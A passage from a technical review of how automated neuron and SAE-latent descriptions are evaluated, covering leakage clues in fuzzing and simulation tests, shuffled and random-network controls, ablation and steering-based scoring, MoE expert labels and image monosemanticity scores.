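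Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before interpreting such differences. The check repeats the evaluation while varying one factor, usually the draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. The lift threshold is lenient, since with 250 latents, two top-ten lists that share only one latent have a lift of 2.6.

They also propose that every paper report the following:

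- the corpus's name, size and subject matter
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

This list omits the scorer and the way the test items are built, which can matter just as much.

### Getting the answers from the test items

Repeated runs can't reveal a clue that is present in every run, and such a clue could even make scores more repeatable. Chen looked for clues directly, using explanation-free rules, which predict the answers only from how the test items were built.

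The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, where the code marks tokens differently in activating and non-activating passages. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. Suppose a latent has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens in an activating passage and zero on the rest. Only the first token reaches the threshold of 3, so the passage has one mark. But all three tokens count as active, so if the other activating passages are similar, n is 3 and every non-activating passage has three marks.

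In the stored runs for an SAE on GPT-2 small, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating ones 3.6. Chen tested a rule that answers yes whenever the number of marks differs from n. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969 over 1,001 runs covering 500 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it n, which the code computes from the activations. A rule that doesn't use n can answer no to the passages with the most marks in a run and yes to the others. It scored 0.905 on the same runs, but Chen devised it after seeing the first results. Chen then fixed the rule before testing it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the scorers scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the rule scored 0.837 and the scorers 0.794, but this difference is too uncertain to show that the rule was better.

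Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by running a published version of the scoring code. This version reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence for the reconstruction. However, nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm exactly which version Neuronpedia used.

The positions of the marks are just as revealing. The activating passages in the GPT-2 runs are centred on the peak activation, so the middle token is almost always marked. In the non-activating passages, the code chooses the marked positions with the same random seed each time, and they rarely include the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. EleutherAI's current pipeline doesn't centre its passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating passage. When Chen built items with the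 same procedure, answering yes whenever that token was unmarked scored 0.978. Detection avoids these clues because the scorer sees no marks.

A simple formula gives the best balanced accuracy that any rule can get from such a clue:

½ (1 + D)

where D is the total variation distance between the clue's distributions in the two groups of passages. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. If 90% of activating passages have one mark, 10% have two, and all non-activating passages have two, D is 0.9 and the best rule scores 0.95. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, no rule based on marks alone can beat 0.5 on average.

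### Clues in simulation tests

Centred passages also affect simulation. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 on the middle token of every passage and 0 elsewhere. On 500 latents from the GPT-2 SAE, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.732 with the recorded activations.

If a latent is active only on middle tokens, the rule's correlation is

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Here π is the share of tokens that are in the middle of a passage, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on those tokens divided by their mean. Suppose there are 25 passages of 17 tokens each, and the latent is equally active on the middle token of 20 passages and inactive everywhere else. Then π is 1/17, κ is 0.5, and the rule scores 0.89 without using anything about the latent's meaning.

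Scores on these passages are therefore hard to interpret. Jev, the commercial model Chen used as a simulator, averaged 0.478 on the passages for 49 of the latents, which would seem decent without the comparison to the rule.

OpenAI's original test passages have a different clue, which is each text's average activation. The top-and-random set for each GPT-2 XL neuron has five top-activating texts, whose average activation is much higher than the other texts'. For 400 of these neurons, Chen scored a predictor that assigns every token its text's true average activation. Its predictions don't show which word in a text activates the neuron, but its score averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

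This predictor uses the recorded activations, so it isn't a realistic competitor. Its score is the maximum for any prediction that is constant within each text. A simpler predictor needs only the order of the texts in OpenAI's files, which list the five top texts first. Predicting 1 on those five and 0 on the rest scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows how much correlation someone could get by separating the top texts from the random ones.

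### Whether the clues distort published results

A rule's success shows that the clues exist, but scorers may not use them. Chen tested this by comparing activating passages from the same run. If a scorer relied on the number of marks, it would more often reject activating passages with n marks, because they resemble the non-activating ones. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Llama 3.1 70B rejected those passages more often.

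The position of the marks may have influenced Gemini's judgments. Gemini accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, while for Llama the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. Passages with an off-centre peak might also be harder to judge, but then the difference for Llama should have been larger.

The most direct test is to remove the clues. Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length, which lowered the rules' scores to about 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by only 0.001 from its original 0.861. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.028 higher without the clues, although a quarter of its responses were unusable.

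This result also shows a problem with Chen's proposed standard, under which a score counts as evidence about the description only if it beats every explanation-free rule on the same items and the score from a shuffled description doesn't. Llama's 0.861 is below a rule's 0.969 on the original items, so it fails, yet its score apparently didn't depend on the marks. A failure therefore means that the test can't establish where the score came from, not that the description is bad. Rebuilding the items without the clues is more informative than comparing the score with a rule.

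Chen doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. For 49 latents, Jev's scores on the centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages cut at random positions, and 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. A test specified in advance found no evidence that the clue had reordered the latents. But the test also found nothing when Chen planted a position clue for some latents, because the clue raised the scores without changing the order much. The test's ability to detect a real reordering is therefore unknown.

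Chen also examined a published comparison in which a larger SAE for Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and a smaller one 0.73. With Llama as the scorer, removing the clues changed the gap between them by only 0.004. This is evidence that the clues didn't affect the gap, but it doesn't show that the larger SAE is better, because Llama hadn't reproduced the published gap.

### Splitting the correlation within and between texts

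The two skills that the pooled correlation rewards, recognising active texts and finding the right tokens in them, can be separated exactly:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the within-text part, and r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its activations. The second is the between-text part, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' real and simulated averages, with each text weighted by its length. η² is the share of variance in the real activations that comes from differences between text averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations.

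In the earlier chess-and-law example, the real activations were 0, 0, 8, 2 in the chess text and 0, 6, 0, 0 in the legal text. The simulated activations were 0, 0, 10, 2 in the chess text and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the legal text. The correlation between the real and simulated activations was 60 / √(72 × 86), or 0.76.

The real activations average 2.5 in the chess text and 1.5 in the legal text, and the simulated ones average 3 and 0. After subtracting each text's averages, the products of the real and simulated activations sum to 54, all from the chess text, because the simulated activations don't vary in the legal text. The remaining 6 comes from the differences between the averages. The part of the score within texts is therefore 54 / √(72 × 86), or 0.69, and the part between texts is 6 / √(72 × 86), or 0.08. They add up to 0.76 before rounding, and most of that comes from finding the right chess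 tokens.

Chen found that Jev, the newer simulator, scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on OpenAI's 400 neurons. Of that lead, 0.027 came from better judging which texts were active, and only 0.010 came from better predicting activations within texts. On passages cut at random positions for SAE latents, by contrast, 0.285 of Jev's total score of 0.331 came from predictions within texts.

The part of a score that comes from differences between texts is legitimate if the description identifies the subject that activates a unit. But the part that comes from differences within texts is better evidence that the description identifies the right tokens. Reporting both parts would help with units that stay active throughout a passage, like some of the residual-stream coordinates in Pythia-70M.

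### Shuffled descriptions

To check whether the scorer uses the description, researchers can give it the description of another unit and keep everything else the same. The score should fall to the level of chance. Chen obtained these results:

| Test | Right description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation, 49 latents on randomly cut passages | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation, same passages | 0.194 | 0.019 |
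| Jev, simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, detection, 50 latents on centred passages | 0.803 | 0.504 |

Two other open models of the same type as Jev scored no better with the right description than with a shuffled one, so they failed as simulators.

Passing this control doesn't rule out the use of clues. Chen trained a small model on the centred passages to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on new latents and kept only 31% of that score when the descriptions were shuffled. But when Chen trained the same model without any descriptions, it scored 0.438, or 83% of the original score, so the drop from shuffling doesn't show that most of the first model's performance came from the descriptions. When given a wrong description, the first model may have followed it even though the token's position would have been a better guide. On passages cut at random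 positions, it scored 0.193.

### Networks with random weights

The remaining controls change the network or the SAE. If a high score is supposed to indicate a feature the network learned, latents from an untrained network should score lower.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each trained model, they made three random counterparts. The first had the weights from before training, the second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). For comparison, they also fed random noise into the trained model in place of the embeddings, with new noise every time a token appeared. They scored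 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models got larger.

A random network can produce describable latents because it still processes the same token in a similar way each time, so the SAE can find a latent for that token. In the 6.9-billion-parameter network before training, Heap and colleagues found one latent whose strongest examples all contained the word "papers" and another for "trainers". The noise control removes this consistency by giving the same word a different vector each time.

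Random weights can preserve structure already in the input. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features with only a few active, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active, but their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their input look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

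The descriptions of these latents may still be correct. A latent that responds only to "papers" is monosemantic in the sense that it can be described, whether or not the network has learned anything. But the result undermines the inference that a latent with a high score represents a feature produced by training.

To find a difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy

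H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. If a latent responds to a single token, H is 0, and if it responds equally to eight tokens, H is 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents. In the random networks it generally stayed lower. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had high scores.

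Entropy alone can't identify good latents, since the noise control also had high entropy. But a high score combined with high entropy is much better evidence of learning than a high score alone. For the same reason, OpenAI's baseline, a lookup table of average activations per token, is useful alongside a random network. The table would predict the "papers" latent almost perfectly.

Some earlier studies did find clear differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which Heap and colleagues consider consistent with their results for small models. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Their explanation is that individual words and concepts are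 rare in text, so a random network can inherit a sparse structure that matches meaning, whereas useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare. These differences suggest a random control needs to use the same architecture, layer and kind of data as the model under study.

The scores were also insensitive to some large changes in the SAE. For Pythia-1B, a very small SAE with only four latents active per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its explanation scores were similar. However, an SAE that had barely been trained scored much lower in later layers.

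### SAEs with random parts

A network can be fully trained and still have an SAE that learns little about it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

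- a frozen decoder, whose directions are random and never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- a frozen encoder, where training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder

The main test used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and scored 200 latents of each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 top passages, then judged 50 activating and 50 random passages. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the soft-frozen decoder (0.87 in the paper's abstract). These figures come from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

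Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They calculate that a given feature direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than this suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Turning it 37° towards the feature raises their cosine similarity to 0.6, far above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance. More importantly, the encoder can learn freely, and it determines when a latent is active, which is all that detection tests.

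The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for explanation scores, and its scores were much lower, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7. Because some latents scored this well with random activation patterns, a few good examples aren't evidence of learning. But the averages suggest that explanation scores depend on what the encoder learns. The soft-frozen result supports the narrower conclusion that a latent can be well described even if its decoder direction doesn't match any of the network's features.

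One could object that SAEs represent features through groups of latents, so individual directions don't need to match anything. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and manipulate latents individually. They also trained probes to predict concepts from the five most relevant latents. The best restricted SAE scored 3% to 8% below the fully trained one, and they consider this a small advantage for training. However, the advantage is consistent, and choosing the best latents from over 70,000 favours even random ones, because some will match a concept by chance. They present their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

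### The order in which to run the checks

It makes sense to check that the scorer uses the description before measuring how repeatable the score is, because a clue in the test items can produce very stable scores even if the scorer ignores the description.

1. Shuffle the descriptions among units of the same kind and rerun the scorer on the same items. If the score hardly changes, the scorer is unsuitable or the items give away the answers, and further checks can wait. For experts, swapping labels within a layer also tests whether vague labels such as "word fragments in technical terms" are specific to one expert.

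2. Score the items with explanation-free rules based on the number of marks, their position and the order of the texts. This requires no language model. If a rule does well, rebuild the items by cutting passages at random positions and giving non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones. For simulation, also report the parts within and between texts.

3. Repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, training a new SAE if the units are latents. This is necessary only if the score is supposed to show that the network learned something. A random MoE model would be a useful control for experts, since its router would probably still send many occurrences of the same token to the same experts, and labels based on particular tokens might then score well without any training.

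4. Repeat the evaluation with several independent draws, and report the ICC if the aim is to rank individual units or the variation in the average if the aim is to compare groups. Van der Ben and colleagues redrew the passages for the explainer and generated new descriptions each time. Keeping the description fixed and redrawing only the test passages would show how much of the variation comes from the test itself, and therefore whether adding more test passages would help.

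## Testing whether the explained unit changes the model's output

A description can predict when a unit is active without explaining what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "full stops" predicts its activations equally well in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them using simulation, detection or fuzzing. To do that, they have to change the unit's activation and measure how the model's output changes.

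### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues proposed a first step in this direction alongside the simulation score. In ablation scoring, researchers insert the simulated activations into the model in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's probabilities for the next token at each position in a text x. The simulated activations s(x) replace neuron n's real activations in the numerator, and the neuron's mean activation μ replaces them at every position in the denominator. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the altered and original probabilities, averaged over positions, and E is the average over texts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as the mean does, and negative if they change it more.

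In this invented example, a neuron responds only to full stops that end a sentence, but its description is just "full stops". The simulator therefore also predicts some activity on the full stop in "e.g.". The table gives the probability that the next word starts with a capital letter, as if this were the model's only output.

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation | Mean activation | Divergence, simulated | Divergence, mean |
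|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop ending a sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.147 |
| Full stop in "e.g." | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary word | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.014 |

The divergences add up to 0.047 for the simulated activations and 0.175 for the mean, so the score is 1 − 0.047/0.175, or 0.73.

Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. The divergence grows with the square of the change in activation when that change is small. If the output is also about equally sensitive at every position, the ablation score is close to the explained variance, which equals r² when the simulated activations have the best possible scale. A simulation score of 0.8 would then correspond to an ablation score of about 0.64. This relationship fails when the simulator's errors fall on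 tokens where the output is unusually sensitive to the neuron, or when the simulated activations have the wrong scale, which lowers the ablation score but not the correlation.

Because the score is a ratio, a neuron with almost no influence on the model's output can score well. If every divergence in the table were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.73. Ablation scoring also doesn't show whether the full-stop neuron prepares capital letters or counts sentences, because the description only has to predict activations, and one that does so perfectly scores 1 in either case.

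Later work replaces many units at once. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that reproduces a layer's output from its input. A language model replaces the part of the transcoder that computes the latents' activations, predicting each activation from the latent's description and the text. In a similar experiment on Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI compares the results with Gemma's performance when it runs on the SAE's own reconstruction. This is the right upper limit because even perfect simulation can't undo the SAE's errors.

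### An audit of OpenAI's best descriptions

A few months after OpenAI released its descriptions, Huang, Geiger and colleagues published the first systematic challenge to them, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested the descriptions first by observing activations and then by changing those activations.

The observational test treats a description as a set of strings and checks whether the neuron activates on all of those strings and no others. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to assess whether the description covered them.

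Average recall was 0.50, even lower than the precision of 0.64, and the average F1 was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so descriptions paired with their own neurons contain information, but they are far less accurate than their simulation scores suggest. The neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and the one for reflexive pronouns activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

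A description with such errors can still get a high simulation score because, as with the "stop" latent, random test passages seldom contain the strings that would show it is too broad. If one text in 1,000 contains such a string, the five random texts in OpenAI's test have a 0.5% chance of including one.

Some of the errors may reflect the strictness of the test, which counts any activation above zero, however weak. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This suggests that an explanation scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8. The simulation score may still be useful across all neurons, because every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

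For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues took prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and swapped in activations from another prompt. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They measured the share of prompt pairs in which the swap produced the expected answer.

They tested four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Because a single neuron rarely carries a whole concept, they swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% to all of them, and compared three ways of choosing the group:

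- by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked the neurons to the concept
- by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test prompts
- at random

Using descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing them at random. The exception was numbers, where using descriptions worked better than random choice but still far worse than choosing neurons by their activations.

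Choosing neurons by their activations had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves. But its success shows that some subset of neurons could pass the test, which rules out one explanation for the descriptions' failure. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens produced 80% of the effect of swapping them all. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. That is weak evidence against any one description, since a neuron can help to represent the year without being able to override hundreds of others that do the same.

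### Intervention scoring

OpenAI's descriptions were never meant to cover a neuron's effects, so it is unsurprising that they predict them badly. Paulo and colleagues instead write a separate description of what a unit does to the output, and score that. They steer the model, which means that they raise an SAE latent's activation while the model writes, and test whether the resulting text makes the description more probable:

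S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

Here z is the description, and p is the probability that a scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, assigns to it. The scorer reads the text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the description completes the sentence. If the probability of "Asia" is 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the unsteered text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39.

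Strong steering makes any latent easy to describe, because the model produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities from their ordinary values, using KL divergence. For each latent, they adjust the steering until this divergence is within about 10% of a target.

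The explainer sees ten prompts along with the tokens that steering makes more likely, and the test uses 30 other prompts. The model writes at most eight new tokens for each test prompt. That is enough to detect a latent that promotes certain words, but would probably be too few to detect the effect of one that counted sentences.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from a random SAE, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with shuffled ones. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Even in later layers, random latents had no describable effect.

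Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One latent, for example, makes the model produce words about reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. They call such units output features. In principle, one could describe this latent's inputs as text where a word about reputation is likely to come next, but a scorer would have to predict the next word as well as the model does to apply that description.

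The negative correlation means that a low fuzzing score is weak evidence that a late-layer latent is polysemantic. It doesn't mean that good descriptions of inputs are bad descriptions of effects, because the two scores are for different descriptions of the same latent.

### Describing a unit by its output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used the same tests to compare descriptions of the inputs that activate a unit with descriptions of the unit's effects on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, they described about 12,000 neurons and SAE latents from four language models, using three kinds of evidence.

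MaxAct is the standard method, based on top-activating passages. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the unit's direction:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the unit's direction, W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange holds the unit at a high activation on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Only TokenChange directly measures an effect on the model's output, because VocabProj never runs the model.

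In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In the output test, the model that contains the unit continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the unit amplified to four strengths. It then repeats this for two other randomly chosen units. A judge reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

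MaxAct was better on the input test, while VocabProj and TokenChange were usually better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but VocabProj and TokenChange led by only about 6 to 7 points on the output test for residual-stream latents in Gemma-2 2B. On the output test, they also beat the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected for high simulation scores, so choosing the best of many candidates doesn't help if the selection considers only inputs. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests. Even good descriptions often failed the output test, where the best success rates were about 66% for residual-stream latents and 45% to 50% for units in feed-forward layers.

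Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 SAE latents by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input one | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

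One latent activates on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, apparently to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Describing only its inputs or only its effects would be misleading, even though the latent has a single coherent function. A latent whose inputs and effects are each coherent but unrelated to each other is harder to classify. It would look monosemantic on either test alone, and researchers would have to decide whether "monosemantic" requires the two to match.

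Output descriptions can also help activate latents that never fire in the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 apparently dead latents from Gemma-2 2B and built 1,600 prompts for each from its output description and promoted tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the feed-forward ones. Most of the successful prompts were just the beginning-of-sequence token and one other token, so they show that a latent can fire but not what it does in ordinary text.

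For image models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) obtains the description from the steered model. The method adds a latent's direction to the image encoder while the model processes a blank image, and the attached language model generates a description from the encoder's output. The method doesn't need a collection of test images, although it can also include the images that most activate the latent.

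### Steering and removal need controls

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives further examples of units that respond to a concept without controlling it. In the benchmark, AI agents searched for SAE latents that represent given concepts, including Portuguese. Three agents chose the same latent as the human experts, and steering with it made the model answer in fluent Portuguese. Four other agents chose latents whose activations also tracked Portuguese, but steering with those latents produced no Portuguese on any of six prompts.

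However, a unit may contribute to a behaviour even if intervening on it doesn't change the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a chat model's personas, found that removing a single latent rarely changed a behaviour that the latent was known to be involved in. One reason it gives is that several latents may carry the same information, so the others make up for the missing one. Another is that the model can recover the information from other tokens in the text. The study therefore steers each latent in both directions, and accepts an effect only if it appears both with and without random sampling of the output.

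A successful intervention also needs a baseline, since changing any active latent is likely to change the output somewhat. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered latents by one, two and four standard deviations while a model answered multiple-choice questions. For the selected latents, the average effect on the answers clearly grew with steering strength. But the average was a poor guide to individual cases, because the effect grew at every step in only 51.8% of latent-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random active latents.

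When researchers edit SAE latents, they also have to separate the effect of the edit from the SAE's reconstruction error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this by comparing the edited reconstruction with an unedited one instead of with the original model. When Paulo and colleagues set a latent to zero, they add the reconstruction error back, so removing the latent is the only change.

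### The trigger-and-target test for experts

Herbst and colleagues tested whether their one-sentence expert labels predict an expert's effect on the output. They chose ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 20 test sentences from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

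They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each one adds to the target's score:

A = LN(v) · u

Here v is the expert's contribution to the residual stream, u is the vector that the model uses to score the target word, and LN is a linear approximation of the final normalisation. The expert with the matching label usually ranked first or at least in the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not select that expert on control sentences, which were written for other experts in the same layer.

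The control result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token, so the router leaves out an average expert 87.5% of the time anyway. Similarly, any selected expert with a positive contribution automatically ranks in the top eight, because unselected experts contribute nothing. It is stronger evidence that the router consistently selected the expert on its own sentences and that the expert often ranked first, which would happen about one time in eight if the active experts were interchangeable.

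The test is also not fully independent of the labels. The explainer's input included the tokens that each expert promotes according to the logit lens, which uses essentially the same calculation as the attribution. The test uses new sentences, but a systematic error in that calculation would affect both the label and the test.

### What removing an expert would add

Herbst and colleagues run the model once, without changing it, and divide the target's score among the experts. They present this test as causal, but it gives weaker evidence of causation than removing an expert would.

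Direct attribution counts only what an expert adds directly to the final prediction. An expert in layer 4 also affects the inputs to the 11 layers after it, which may amplify its contribution, cancel it or use it for something else. For example, if the full-stop neuron counts sentences, its main effect is on later computation, which direct attribution would miss.

Raising the target's score also doesn't always raise its probability, because the probability depends on the other words' scores too. Suppose "room" and "house" start with equal scores and are the only options. If an expert adds 1 to the score of "room" and 3 to that of "house", the attribution for "room" is positive, but the probability of "room" falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

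An ablation would measure the whole effect. Researchers would remove the expert's contribution at the trigger, run the rest of the model, and compute

effect = log p(target) − log p₋ᵢ(target)

where p₋ᵢ is the probability without expert i. If removing the expert lowers the probability of "room" from 0.60 to 0.15, the effect is log 4, or 1.39. If other experts can supply the same word, the probability may fall only to 0.55, for an effect of 0.09, even though the direct attribution is the same in both cases.

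Researchers would have to decide what replaces the expert. Setting its contribution to zero could give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Using its average contribution avoids much of this problem and isolates what is specific to the sentence. Letting the router select the next-best expert instead tests whether the model needs this expert in particular. In each case, the natural control is to remove another active expert whose contribution on the same token is about as large.

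Removing an expert would be most informative on ordinary text. The trigger-and-target sentences come from the label, so like other tests on generated text, they can't reveal a role that the label omits. A much harder test of a label about role-playing games would be to remove the expert from every passage on which it runs and list the predictions that get worse. Those predictions might all concern role-playing games, or some might concern subjects that the label doesn't mention. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking expert labels with ablations before relying on them.

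## How explanation scores compare with other measures of monosemanticity

A unit can get a low explanation score because the explainer failed to identify what the unit responds to or because the simulator misapplied the description. Several measures avoid both problems by working directly with the inputs that activate the unit. They test whether those inputs have one thing in common, using methods such as similarity calculations, labels or human judgement. Much of the disagreement between measures comes from the choice of method.

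### Similarity between activating inputs

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose the MonoSemanticity score for image models. If a unit responds to one thing, the images that activate it should resemble each other. To measure resemblance, they use an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a vector. The score is

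MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Here sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m, and aₙ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair therefore counts heavily only if both images activate the unit strongly.

Suppose only three images in a collection activate a neuron. Two show parrots, with activations of 1 and 0.8, and one shows a ruler, with an activation of 0.5.

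| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parrot, second parrot | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First parrot, ruler | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second parrot, ruler | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The score is 0.81/1.70, or 0.48. If the third image also showed a parrot, the score would be 0.9. If the ruler's activation were only 0.1, the score would be 0.75, so a second meaning that activates the neuron weakly has little effect on the score.

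Pach and colleagues' printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With 1,000 images, the neuron in the example would score about 0.000002, and no rarely active unit could score near 1. They describe the score as a weighted average and report values up to 1, so they almost certainly used the version above.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asking which set looked more focused on the same thing. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 such questions. Agreement was 94% when the two neurons' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56%, barely above chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The study tested only the top images, although the score covers the whole activation range.

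Pach and colleagues found that SAE latents scored much higher than the original neurons of the image model CLIP, even when the SAE was no wider than the layer. The highest score rose with the SAE's width, reaching 1.00 in the widest, but wider SAEs also have more latents to pick the best from. Across all latents, scores rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer and then fell.

A high score also requires a narrow concept. A neuron that responds to koalas will usually score higher than one that responds to all animals, even though both have a short and accurate description, because koalas look more alike than animals in general do.

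### Similarity without an encoder

The score also depends on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* found that the average similarity between images was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP. A unit that responded to images at random would score about the same as these averages, so a MonoSemanticity score of 0.5 is well above chance with DINOv3 but no better than chance with CLIP.

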